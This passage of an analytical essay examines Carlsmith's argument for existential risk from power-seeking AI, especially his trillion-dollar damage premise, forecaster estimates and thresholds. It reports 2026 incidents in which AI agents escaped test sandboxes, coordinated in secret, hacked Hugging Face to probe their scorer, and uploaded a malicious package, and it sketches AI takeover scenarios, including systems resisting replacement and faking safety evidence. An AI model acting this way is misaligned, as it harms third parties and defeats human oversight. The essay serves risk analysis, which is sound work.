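| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 5.1% | 0.2% |

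The two estimates are surprisingly close through the fourth step. Multiplying the superforecasters' medians gives about a 10% chance that misaligned power-seeking will cause a trillion dollars of damage by 2070, compared with Carlsmith's 13.5%. The superforecasters think the first three premises are twice as likely to hold as Carlsmith does, but that a large failure is much less likely to follow.

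Carlsmith and the superforecasters disagree mainly about what follows a trillion-dollar failure. Carlsmith expects two in five such failures to end in disempowerment, and the superforecasters expect one in twenty. Seeing such a failure might do little to settle their disagreement, because both already consider one a realistic possibility.

Carlsmith has lowered his estimate only a little in response. He didn't find the forecasters' written arguments very persuasive, and he is unsure how much to trust their record on questions that take decades to resolve. He is especially reluctant to defer to their 40% for the last premise, because he thinks whether disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe is largely an ethical question.

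### Why multiplying gives 0.2% and asking gives 1%

When the superforecasters estimated the chance that all six premises were true, their median answer was 1%, about five times the 0.2% in the table. One possible explanation is that people underestimate a risk when they split it into steps. But the gap could also come from combining medians, because the product of several medians can differ from the median of everyone's products. Here is an invented example with three forecasters:

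| Forecaster | High-impact failure | Disempowerment, given the failure | Own product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 5% | 4% |
| B | 5% | 80% | 4% |
| C | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Median | 10% | 10% | 4% |

Multiplying the two median probabilities gives 1%, but the median of the forecasters' individual products is 4%. The gap appears because A and B assign their low probabilities to different steps, much as Aschenbrenner and the engineer do, and not because any forecaster has made a mistake.

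The distortion can also go the other way. Apart from Soares, nine of Open Philanthropy's reviewers gave a number for all six premises. Multiplying their median answers for each premise gives 9.6%, but the median of their individual products is 3.5%. Several of them gave one premise a very low probability, which greatly lowered their product but had little effect on the median for that premise.

Combining medians therefore changed the reviewers' result by a factor of almost three. A fivefold gap among the superforecasters could have the same cause, so it is only weak evidence that splitting the risk biased them. Comparing each forecaster's product with the same person's direct answer would be a better test. Good Judgment asked forecasters to do this in its questionnaire and to say whether the two differed.

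Kokotajlo's six probabilities multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate is 65%. Some of the difference could come from catastrophes that don't satisfy all six premises, though he also worried that splitting the risk into premises makes estimates too low.

The wording of a direct question matters too. In a separate set of questions, the superforecasters' median estimates were a 40% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive by 2070 and, if it did, a 6% chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200. Multiplying these gives 2.4%, more than twice their direct answer about the six premises, though the later deadline probably explains part of the difference.

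### The multiple stage fallacy

Carlsmith acknowledges that splitting a risk into steps can bias the estimate downwards, and Soares thinks the bias is large. If people try to seem reasonable by giving each step a probability near 50%, the product is about 12.5% for three steps and 1.6% for six, whatever the subject. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, and Soares worries that it reflects the number of steps more than the evidence about AI.

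This is known as the multiple stage fallacy. The usual example is a forecast by the journalist Nate Silver, who divided Donald Trump's path to the 2016 Republican nomination into stages and arrived at a very low probability. If Trump got through the early stages, he was probably an effective campaigner, which should have raised his chances in the later ones. Similarly, whatever makes the first few premises about AI true may make the remaining ones likely as well. Soares thinks the later probabilities should often be close to 100%.

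Carlsmith replies that some arguments do need several separate things to happen. For example, a prediction that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you should get a very low probability. He thinks a good argument should have as many steps as the subject requires, and should state any common cause as a separate premise. In the Trump case, that would mean asking directly whether Trump was an effective campaigner. Carlsmith also sees little connection between some of the uncertainties about AI, such as how hard alignment is and when APS systems will arrive.

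The damage step is a good place to look for the bias. Carlsmith tells Soares that almost any AI catastrophe scenario implies a trillion dollars of damage. If so, adding the step should not change the probability of disempowerment, and anyone who lowers their estimate because of it would be making a mistake.

Carlsmith's three-premise version omits the damage step, so it is a partial check on whether the fallacy lowered his estimate. In the six-premise version, the last three premises have a combined probability of 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 25%. The shorter version replaces them with one premise, that deployed misaligned systems will disempower humans on a scale that amounts to existential catastrophe, and he gives this 20%. If the fallacy had lowered his estimate, removing the damage step should have raised it, but it didn't. However, he was trying to keep the two versions consistent,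 and the shorter one also omits the premise about incentives.

Soares's estimates change in the direction he predicts. He gives 85%, 95% and 95% for the three-premise version, which multiply to 77%, and 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100% for the six-premise version, which multiply to 69%. He takes this as a sign that he hasn't fully avoided the fallacy. However, these are rough guesses to the nearest 5%, and lowering one of them by five percentage points would reduce the six-premise product by about four points.

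Carlsmith also wrote versions that ask about each premise in positive terms, because people may think it more respectable to doubt a claim than to accept it. Soares argues that the rewording doesn't solve the problem. Humanity avoids this route to catastrophe if any one of the six premises is false, so assigning each a 50% chance of being false gives a 98% chance of avoiding it.

Soares suggests also listing what humanity needs in order to survive, such as at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem and a competent research culture. With illustrative probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of getting all three is 22.5%. Carlsmith objects that humanity might survive without all of them, since a mediocre research community could still solve an easy problem. This is a good objection to Soares's list but a much weaker one to the damage premise, because few takeovers would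 cause less than a trillion dollars of damage, whereas it is easy to imagine humanity surviving with less than 20 years to prepare.

### Soares's narrow band

Soares objects more specifically to the trillion-dollar step because he thinks only a narrow range of capabilities would let an AI system do a trillion dollars of damage without also letting it kill everyone. In his view, a small improvement in the quality of thinking can produce a sudden jump in what a system can do. He expects he could do a lot with 100,000 hours of work by trained software engineers that he couldn't do with a million hours of work by six-year-olds. AI developers might pass through that narrow range "in a weekend", without seeing a large failure that people could correct. He adds that a trillion dollars isn't a huge sum these days and is happy to make the argument with $10 trillion.

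Carlsmith doubts that capabilities usually jump like this. The first aeroplanes flew only a few hundred feet and took years to improve, and he thinks an AI system that could almost build advanced nanotechnology might already be able to do impressive things. But he has some sympathy for the narrow-band argument and tells Soares that he has been thinking about revising his fifth probability to reflect a closer link between trillion-dollar damage and full disempowerment.

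If Soares is right, the fifth probability should be close to 100%, but that alone doesn't determine the risk. Under Carlsmith's 65% and 40%, out of 100 futures in which the first three premises hold, 26 end in disempowerment and 39 have a large failure that people contain. If the band between a trillion dollars of damage and disempowerment is narrow, most of those 39 failures would instead either stay below a trillion dollars or become takeovers.

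| What replaces most of the contained failures | Fourth step | Fifth step | Disempowerment | Existential catastrophe, with Carlsmith's other credences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 65% | 40% | 26% | 5% |
| Failures below $1 trillion | 27% | 95% | 26% | 5% |
| Takeovers | 65% | 95% | 62% | 12% |

The anonymous engineer and Soares both give high probabilities for the fifth step, 90% and 95% respectively, but for the fourth the engineer gives 10% and Soares gives 95%. The narrow band is therefore compatible with both optimism and pessimism. They disagree about whether people can fix small problems before any system becomes capable of causing a large one.

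The bottom row is one possible explanation for Carlsmith's higher estimate in 2022, though he hasn't said that it is the reason.

The argument is weaker when many systems contribute to the damage. Soares describes what a single system can do, but thousands of weak systems could together reach the threshold even if none of them were close to being able to take over the world. Access matters as well as ability, since a mediocre system that controls a country's payment network could do more damage than a brilliant one on an isolated computer.

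Soares also doubts that a trillion-dollar warning would help. He calls the coronavirus a $10 trillion warning shot about pandemics and predicts that governments still won't ban risky research that makes viruses more dangerous, even though only a handful of academics defend it. He expects AI companies to be much more powerful opponents. *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book Soares later co-wrote, makes the related argument that researchers don't understand AI well enough to make good use of warning signs.

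Carlsmith finds the example of virus research fairly compelling, but he points to the strong reactions against nuclear power after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. He imagines an AI system that crashes the financial system and kills 50 million people with a biological weapon before people stop it by turning off the internet. He expects research bans to follow, and perhaps threats to bomb large computing centres. Soares agrees that such an event might change people's minds, but he thinks it is very unlikely because the system would need to be dangerous enough to kill millions and still weak enough to be stopped.

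### Thresholds measured in deaths

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked about AI disasters of two sizes. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it with 169 forecasters from June to October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. The lower threshold was the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years because of AI. The higher one was extinction, which the organisers defined as a population below 5,000. In a write-up produced with the institute, Hadshar gives these medians:

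| Event caused by AI | Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of humans die | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| More than 10% of humans die | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Dividing the chance of extinction by the chance of the smaller disaster gives something like Carlsmith's fifth probability, but for a much higher threshold. For the period up to 2100, the result is 18% for the superforecasters and 25% for the experts. These are ratios of medians, so they have the same weakness as the products above.

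No one could yet check forecasts for 2050 or 2100, so the organisers rewarded people for predicting what other forecasters would say. Those who predicted this best were less worried about extinction. Hadshar also quotes forecasts from users of the prediction site Metaculus and from an earlier survey by Sandberg and Bostrom, which asked about AI killing a billion people.

| Source of the forecasts for 2100 | Large disaster | Extinction | Extinction divided by disaster |
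|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| Best-scoring fifth of those superforecasters | 1.82% | 0.088% | 5% |
| Tournament AI experts | 12% | 3% | 25% |
| Best-scoring fifth of those experts | 3% | 0.24% | 8% |
| Metaculus users | 3.99% | 1.9% | 48% |
| Sandberg and Bostrom's survey | 5% | 5% | 100% |

The last row is an extreme version of Soares's narrow band, because it implies almost no probability of a disaster that kills a billion people but not everyone. The tournament forecasters thought such disasters were much more likely than extinction. Some of them argued that killing everyone would be extremely hard because millions of people live in remote places, and an AI system would gain little from hunting them down. This is a good reason to expect survivors but a weaker reason to doubt disempowerment, because people in remote villages could survive and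 still have no influence over the future.

The quality of the debate seems to have varied. Some participants later said that their groups had little real argument, and only five AI experts ranked in the best-scoring fifth. The forecasts also depended on views about when AGI would arrive. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters' estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% when they assumed that AGI would arrive by 2070, and the experts' estimate rose from 2% to 6%.

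### A mistaken comparison with Carlsmith

Hadshar lists "Carlsmith, 2070, ~14%" beside the tournament's figures for the death of more than 10% of humanity. According to a footnote, the ~14% is the probability of Carlsmith's fourth premise after taking account of the first three, so it is his 13.5% estimate for a trillion dollars of damage. The arithmetic is right, but a trillion dollars of damage is a much smaller event than the death of more than 10% of humanity.

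At the official US value of a statistical life for 2021, 85,000 deaths would amount to a trillion dollars. Ten per cent of humanity was about 800 million people in 2022, more than 9,000 times as many. A trillion-dollar AI failure might also kill nobody, if most of the losses came from theft or damaged equipment.

Carlsmith also counts only damage from misaligned power-seeking, while the tournament counted deaths caused by AI in general. His deadline is 2070, and he doesn't require the harm to happen within five years. Hadshar notes that the outside forecasts may use different definitions or dates, but a reader who saw only the table might conclude that Carlsmith agreed with the tournament's experts, who gave 12% by 2100.

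Carlsmith's 13.5% is better understood as an upper limit on his probability that misaligned power-seeking kills 800 million people, which could be much lower. The damage from such a disaster would exceed a trillion dollars even if each death counted for only $1,250, so any such disaster that satisfies the first three premises would also satisfy the fourth.

The superforecasters' estimates are a better guide to how much the threshold matters. The Good Judgment group's medians imply a 10.4% chance of a trillion-dollar failure by 2070. The tournament's superforecasters put the chance of a tenth of humanity dying at 0.73% by 2050 and 2.13% by 2100. Between the two thresholds, the probability falls by a factor of about 5 to 14, while the damage grows by a factor of more than 9,000 if deaths are priced as above.

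A power law through those points would have a tail exponent between about 0.17 and 0.29. That is much closer to the invented curve's 0.143 than to the 0.74 for cyber incidents, so even these relatively sceptical forecasters seem to expect AI disasters to have a very thick tail. The comparison is rough because the two groups answered different questions, and because the tournament's figures include deaths from people misusing AI, which make the tail thicker. Putting a dollar value on this many deaths is also questionable, but a value ten times lower would raise the exponents only to about 0.23 and 0.39.

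A reader makes a similar mistake in a comment on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, comparing the tournament's 2.13% with a 25% estimate from Samotsvety, a group of experienced forecasters. Samotsvety's figure is the chance of a misaligned AI takeover by 2100. A takeover might leave most people alive, and AI could also kill a tenth of humanity without taking over, so the two groups may disagree less than they appear to. The reader admits they hadn't checked the exact definitions.

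### Later questions with lower thresholds

In *Conditional Trees*, a later study by the Forecasting Research Institute, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tried to measure which events would be most informative to forecasters about the risk of extinction. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters and turned their suggestions into 75 questions about possible events. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. The researchers combined these answers into a score for each question, expressed as a percentage of the most that forecasters could learn from any question.

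One question was whether, by 2050, developers will have to try to disable or destroy an AI system, at a cost of more than $5 million, after it has sought power by means such as hacking, manipulating people or copying itself. That threshold is 200,000 times lower than Carlsmith's. The question scored 1.59%, while the best score among the popular questions that McCaslin and colleagues took from forecasting websites was only 0.28%.

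A lower threshold can be more informative because the event is more likely to happen. But the highest score, 6.34%, went to a question about AI causing large-scale deaths followed by an ineffective response. This supports Nanda's suggestion to separate the harm from the response, since people's reaction to a disaster may be as informative about the remaining risk as the size of the losses. Only eight people made the estimates, so the exact scores deserve little weight.

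McCaslin and colleagues also found weak evidence that superforecasters learn more from questions about concrete harm, while worried experts care more about AI capabilities and whether developers have solved alignment. If that is right, a damage threshold may be most useful for persuading sceptics.

How much people disagree also depends on how severe an outcome they are asked about. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, sceptics and worried experts differed by roughly 20 percentage points on the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. They were closer, at 30% and 40% respectively, on a broader question about the next thousand years, which covered extinction, major falls in population and very low reported well-being. The longer period could explain much of the smaller gap, but the broader range of harms probably contributed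 too. Similarly, the superforecasters and Carlsmith were close on trillion-dollar damage but far apart on disempowerment.

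## Cases where damage and danger come apart

Some of the forecasters who thought a trillion-dollar failure unlikely expected smaller failures to happen first and people to learn from them. In 2026, two leading AI developers disclosed that their systems had broken into other organisations' computers during tests of hacking ability. The damage was far less than a trillion dollars, but much of the behaviour resembled what Carlsmith worries about.

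### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents run by OpenAI broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Agents are AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. Most of these agents were copies of an internal OpenAI research model. OpenAI had set them a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent must use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a secret piece of text. OpenAI had tried to cut them off from the internet and from one another.

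The main independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents had started leaving one another messages in a shared software store. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many agents had impossible tasks. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another.

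Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the secret text without solving the tasks. But they believed an automated scorer would read their records and reject answers obtained this way, so they looked for information about the scorer, including at Hugging Face. OpenAI's version of the test never made that check, and the attack did not improve their scores.

METR used AI to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. It found that 97 were seeking information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 were seeking solutions or records of other attempts, but 66 also showed a broader interest in credentials or shared computers. OpenAI likewise found that some agents had stopped working on their own tasks and were gathering access for what they called the "collective". Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, and a few refused to take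 part, but METR found none that tried to alert a human.

These findings about motive are provisional. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had more than a thousand very long transcripts to review. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to read the transcripts, and had no time to check the classifications in detail.

Neither account estimates the losses. The agents took a limited amount of private data from Hugging Face, and OpenAI says its own customers' data was unaffected. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing resources to help build defences. Even if the damage had been that large, it would take 10,000 such incidents to reach a trillion dollars.

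The agents had gained considerable power despite the low cost. They had administrator-level access to several groups of Hugging Face's servers, and a week later they had similar access to a research cluster at OpenAI. They were looking for information, and destroying things wouldn't have helped them find it. Agents with the same access and a reason to wipe the servers could have done far more damage.

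### Anthropic's four incidents

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three break-ins by Claude models, and Anthropic later found a fourth. In each case, Claude was attempting a hacking exercise against a fictional target. Claude had been told it had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open.

In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen outside systems installed it, probably all belonging to security companies that scan new packages. Claude entered one company's database using login details the company had leaked. It also looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number it needed to open an account. PyPI removed the package within an hour.

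Claude repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation. Anthropic initially took this largely at face value, but revised its view in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from the incident one piece at a time, and the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident itself, Claude had clearly recognised only about 1% as real. Adding hints that the internet was real made Claude more likely to acknowledge the possibility, but didn't significantly change what it did. Only an explicit statement that the system was real reliably stopped Claude from uploading the package by its original route.

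Anthropic attributes the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness. It found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempts to evade oversight. But the faulty setup can't explain every such case. In a separate incident mentioned in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online during tests by the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given it internet access.

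### Power-seeking or reckless pursuit of a task?

A system can seek power without having any goal beyond its task. Carlsmith bases his argument on the instrumental convergence hypothesis, which is that money, computers and freedom from interference help with almost any objective, so a capable planner with a flawed objective will usually have a reason to acquire them. In his example, AI players in a simulated game of hide-and-seek learned to take control of blocks and ramps, although they earned rewards only for hiding or seeking successfully.

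Under Carlsmith's definition, a system must be trying to gain or keep power, in ways its designers did not intend, because of a problem with its objectives. His examples of power-seeking include breaking out of a contained environment, hacking, and coordinating illicitly with other AI systems. The Hugging Face agents were clearly trying to gain power in unintended ways.

The agents' objectives were probably a problem too. OpenAI wanted them to solve the tasks, but many pursued a passing score by any means they could find. Carlsmith sees this gap between what designers want and what a system learns to pursue as a major source of misalignment. He and OpenAI both illustrate it with a boat-racing program that drove in circles to collect points instead of finishing the race.

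In the attack, some agents gave up their own chance of passing so that others could learn about the scorer. This doesn't fit the usual picture, in which power-seeking systems try to preserve themselves, but it isn't necessarily reassuring. Carlsmith notes that a system can have reasons to help others with similar objectives, including copies of itself, and a group whose members will sacrifice themselves for it could be hard to stop.

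The Anthropic incidents are harder to classify because they depend partly on what Claude believed. A system that honestly mistakes a real company for a fictional one is making an error of fact, like Carlsmith's trading system that misjudges a share price. Claude Opus 4.7 came closest to this kind of error. It recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was covered by the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target. When researchers added clues that the attack was unauthorised, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often.

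Mythos 5 looks more like a case of misaligned power-seeking, because signs that it might be harming real people barely affected its actions. The same behaviour can be both reckless and power-seeking, as when a system pursues its task regardless of harm to others and takes any access that might help.

It is less clear whether losses from these incidents would count towards the fourth premise, which covers only deployed systems. Carlsmith allows for unintentional deployment, and a test that spills over onto other companies' servers might qualify. He also defines practical alignment relative to the inputs a system receives, so the same model could be practically aligned for customers and misaligned in a test. OpenAI found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software used for ChatGPT.

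### What a small incident says about a large one

These incidents add almost nothing to a damage total, but they are still evidence about the chance of a trillion-dollar failure. The strength of that evidence depends on how often similar incidents would happen in futures that turn out well. Carlsmith expects a good number of warning shots before any really large failure, so seeing one should not change his estimate much, though the response to it may be more informative.

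The following numbers are invented, except for Carlsmith's 65%. Suppose an incident like the one at Hugging Face happens in 95% of futures with a trillion-dollar failure and 80% of futures without one. Suppose also that people respond strongly to the incident in 30% of the futures that go on to have such a failure and 60% of those that don't.

| What an estimator has seen | Chance of a trillion-dollar failure |
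|---|---|
| No incident or response yet | 65% |
| An incident, but not yet the response | 69% |
| An incident and a strong response | 52% |
| An incident and a weak response | 79% |

The incident alone raises the estimate by four percentage points, while the response changes it by 10 to 17. All four figures assume that the first three premises are true. An incident could also change an estimator's view of those premises, especially the one about how hard it is to build aligned systems.

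### Do warnings lead to correction?

Carlsmith gives good reasons to expect some correction. Weaker systems are easier to stop and worse at predicting when they will get caught, so people should see failures while they are still manageable. Early failures also leave more time for research and new rules. People have held back from powerful technologies before. Carlsmith says that in 1950 he would have expected nuclear weapons to spread further than they did.

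A response can fix the visible behaviour without fixing its cause, as happened at OpenAI before the attack on Hugging Face. In late May, one team saw an agent using a message board and found instances of unauthorised internet access. In early July, heavy traffic from agents crashed the shared software store. The security team closed a known hole, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the store, which also erased the agents' messages. OpenAI restarted its tests on 7 July, and by the next day agents had created a new message board. The repairs had not changed the agents' tendency to look for ways around the restrictions. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for the response did not yet understand how significant the agents' communication was.

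More capable systems may also wait until an attempt is likely to succeed. Carlsmith points out that a system may need about as much awareness to see the benefits of power as to avoid getting caught, so the period of clumsy, visible attempts could be short or never happen. The Hugging Face agents did not wait. METR found that they often tried to get past automated security checks that blocked their next move, but rarely seemed to think about hiding from people.

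Anthropic's later tests show that improvement can be hard to measure. In a simulated version of the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. The newer models did this only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the results to the real world. It also found that one type of monitoring software would have missed the original incident, because the monitor accepted Claude's reasoning that nothing real was at stake.

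Carlsmith also worries that some developers will understand the danger and carry on. Both companies did slow down after the incidents. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot", locked away the research model, paused some training of models it planned to release and kept its largest planned training run on hold. It also began requiring automated monitoring of its stronger models' written reasoning during tests and training that involve tools. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

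Anthropic paused external hacking tests of its unreleased models. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that the company lifted the pause before completing its full investigation, while introducing new rules for outside testers and moving 150 product engineers to work mainly on security. Anthropic also gave METR wide access for an independent investigation.

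These were substantial responses, but the companies set the terms of their own pauses, and competitors were free to continue. By late August, OpenAI was slowly resuming some research under its new controls, while other work needed further security upgrades. OpenAI expects many other companies' models, including some that anyone can download, to reach similar capabilities soon.

METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones, ideally with independent researchers. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented dozens more at the major AI companies.

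Lawsuits over such incidents could make developers bear more of the cost of the risks they take, though Carlsmith was pessimistic that they would bear it. But if courts award only the losses that victims can prove, an incident that causes little loss will lead to a small penalty, however alarming the AI's behaviour was.

### A $2 trillion disaster that makes the world safer

A very expensive failure can leave humanity safer than before. Suppose that in 2040 the AI systems that run payments for several large countries resist being replaced by locking out the staff and moving money into accounts they control. Banks and ports close for a month, costing $2 trillion in lost output. Engineers then remove every copy, recover the money and trace the behaviour to a fault in training. Governments require all developers to test for that fault, and they enforce the rule well.

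This event clearly meets the fourth premise. The table gives figures for the danger at three points. The 26% is Carlsmith's estimate given that the first three premises are true, and the other figures are invented.

| Time | Damage so far | Chance of eventual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Before the failure | $0 | 26% |
| Third week, with the systems still in control of payments | $1.5 trillion | 60% |
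| A year later, with the safeguards in force | $2 trillion | 5% |

The danger can fall after a failure is corrected, even though the total damage cannot. A 5% chance of disempowerment after a successful correction is consistent with Carlsmith's 40% chance after a trillion-dollar failure, because the 40% is an average that also includes futures in which correction fails.

Whether the disaster reduced the risk depends on what we compare it with. The first reports would be bad news, because they would show that developers had deployed dangerous systems. But once those systems were in use, discovering the fault in 2040 could be much safer than discovering it in 2060. It would have been better still if an incident that did $2 million of damage, a millionth as much, had led to the same rules.

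Full correction is a demanding assumption. Carlsmith thinks an adequate response would probably have to make alignment easier, weaken the incentives to deploy risky systems or reduce the number of people able to do so. If safe systems are more expensive or less capable, developers who ignore the rules will have an advantage. Other systems with the same fault might also have behaved well during the crisis because they were waiting for a better opportunity.

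History gives some support for expecting restraint after a disaster. Carlsmith's impression is that armies used chemical weapons less in combat in the Second World War than in the First. He also mentions human cloning, but that is a weaker precedent because people rejected it mainly for ethical reasons, without a disaster first.

If engineers recovered the money but never found the training fault, the damage would still be $2 trillion. The danger could then be greater than before, especially if people believed they had solved the problem.

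### Losing power without a disaster

AI systems could also take power while causing little damage. Carlsmith compares advanced AI to imaginary chimpanzees that scientists have engineered to be more intelligent than humans. The chimpanzees work in a laboratory for food and entertainment. They can design vaccines, cure cancer and help people win elections, so anyone who refuses to use them falls behind. People keep giving them more influence, and even if the chimpanzees cooperate sincerely at first, they may eventually have opportunities to take power.

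AI systems could earn money by selling services, pay people to work for them, lobby against monitoring and make themselves hard to replace. Carlsmith suggests that they might eventually operate in the open, with some human support. Suppose that by 2060 they run most hospitals, factories and armies, and refuse to return control to governments. If everything keeps running, damage might stay below a trillion dollars until 2070, even though almost everyone has permanently lost power.

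It is unclear whether this case meets the fourth premise. Permanent control of the world's factories and armies is plainly "high-impact", but its damage falls short of the dollar threshold. An estimator could count the loss of control itself as damage, as in the earlier illustration that valued disempowerment at $600 trillion. Every disempowerment would then exceed the threshold by definition, but the damage would no longer be separate evidence of danger.

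Damage might stay low because people give in to an AI system, even though that is the more dangerous choice. If governments shut down the internet to remove a system that had copied itself everywhere, the cost could push the event past the threshold. If they let the system keep its power to avoid that cost, the recorded damage might be small. Carlsmith thinks that sharing power on these terms would probably mean the situation had become "quite dire", because the system would still have reasons and opportunities to gain more.

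People could also hand over power willingly, and Carlsmith does not assume that this would be wrong. Some AI systems may deserve moral consideration, and he thinks sharing power with them may ultimately be right, provided that people fully understand what they are choosing. His argument concerns only disempowerment that people did not intend. The table compares four ways AI systems could gain power peacefully.

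| How AI systems gain power | Misaligned power-seeking? | A trillion dollars of damage? |
|---|---|---|
| They sell useful services while hiding a plan to keep control | Yes | No |
| They fake evidence of their safety so that people trust them with more | Yes | No |
| Competing companies and states give more and more control to obedient systems | No | No |
| People knowingly decide to transfer power | No | No |

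Only the first two belong in Carlsmith's argument, but a damage threshold treats all four alike. To tell them apart, an investigator would have to know what the systems were trying to do and what people understood when they gave up control.

### How well the threshold sorts

Carlsmith offered the trillion-dollar figure only as an example of high impact, and he describes the premises as dividing his main uncertainties into "chunks" that feel roughly right. In the sequence the premises cover, people deploy flawed systems, the failures become more serious, and people don't correct them adequately. Damage and danger would usually rise together in that case, so the threshold could be a useful rough marker even if it misclassifies unusual cases.

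How useful it is depends on how rare those cases are. The next table shows 100 futures in which the first three premises are true, using Carlsmith's 65% and 40% and the earlier assumption that another four futures end in disempowerment without a trillion dollars of damage.

| | Damage above $1 trillion | Damage of $1 trillion or less | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disempowerment | 26 | 4 | 30 |
| No disempowerment | 39 | 31 | 70 |
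| Total | 65 | 35 | 100 |

Disempowerment happens in 40% of the futures above the threshold and 11% of those below it, so the threshold helps predict disempowerment, but only roughly. Learning only that damage had passed a trillion dollars would raise the estimated chance of disempowerment from 30% to just 40%, because people contain most of the large failures. If 14 of the 35 low-damage futures ended in disempowerment instead of four, the chance would be 40% on both sides of the threshold, and the threshold would not help predict disempowerment at all.

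Carlsmith doesn't estimate how likely a low-damage takeover is. A system that could take power quietly would have good reason to, since open conflict would provoke resistance. But the threshold applies to the combined harm from all misaligned systems, and a world with one system waiting to take power quietly would probably also contain many less careful ones. Their thefts and sabotage could push the total past a trillion dollars while the waiting system was still behaving well.

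## Other measures and other thresholds

Carlsmith needed a threshold between the deployment of a flawed AI system and the loss of nearly all human power, and he chose a trillion dollars of damage. Legislators, companies and other researchers have set thresholds for other purposes, ranging from a thousandth of that amount to ten times as much. A few measures are based on whether people can still control the systems rather than on damage.

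### Bostrom and Ćirković's range

In the introduction to the essay collection *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković gave a range for the threshold of a global catastrophe. They considered a disaster that kills 10,000 people or does $10 billion of damage, such as a major earthquake, too small to qualify. One that kills 10 million people or does $10 trillion of damage, such as an influenza pandemic, qualifies even if some regions escape it. They left the definition vague between these points and saw no need yet for a precise cutoff.

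A trillion dollars falls within the vague range between $10 billion and $10 trillion. A failure that caused just enough damage to meet Carlsmith's fourth premise might therefore not count as a global catastrophe, though one as costly as the Covid-19 total he cites would. The forecasting tournament's threshold, the death of a tenth of humanity, is about 80 times the upper end of the range for deaths.

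The vagueness does no harm in a book, where nobody has to decide whether a $3 trillion flood qualifies, but forecasters need a precise threshold. On the thinner-tailed curve used earlier, the chance of a high-impact failure falls from 65% at $1 trillion to 33% at $10 trillion, so two forecasters who disagreed only about the threshold could give very different answers. The range also leaves out cause and recovery. A pandemic that the world recovers from in five years can cost as much as the early stages of an AI takeover.

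Bostrom and Ćirković measure damage in both deaths and dollars, so they don't have to state a dollar value for a life. But both ends of their range imply a value of $1 million per death, less than a tenth of the official US value for 2021.

### Apollo Research's three classes

Stix and colleagues wanted a definition of loss of control that governments could use. They reviewed 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies, looking for passages that explained in some detail how an AI system could bring about a particular outcome. They kept the 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four published definitions of loss of control. Only 12 of these described the outcome concretely enough to estimate its cost.

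They sort these scenarios by severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to stop the AI system from doing more harm and to interrupt harm already under way. Dollar amounts are a proxy for both. The table shows 10 of the 12 scenarios, with the four about extinction in one row.

| Scenario | Basis of the estimate | Cost |
|---|---|---|
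| An AI system copies itself, steals money and bribes people to approve its work | The scenario mentions "billions of dollars" | $3 billion |
| An email assistant makes people anxious and distrustful | Medical costs if another 1% of US adults had an anxiety disorder | $6.3 billion a year |
| AI systems impose blackouts in the US and EU | 5–15% of electricity demand unmet for three months | $2.3 trillion |
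| A security system locks administrators out of US infrastructure | Losses from two hurricanes, scaled up to the whole country | $13.3 trillion |
| An AI system helps terrorists release biological weapons | The cost of Covid-19 | $14.4 trillion |
| People shut down a web of automated companies they depend on | A 15% fall in world output, as in the Great Depression | $16.7 trillion |
| Human extinction (four scenarios) | Average of the world's total wealth and an older estimate that used $50,000 per life | $543.5 trillion |

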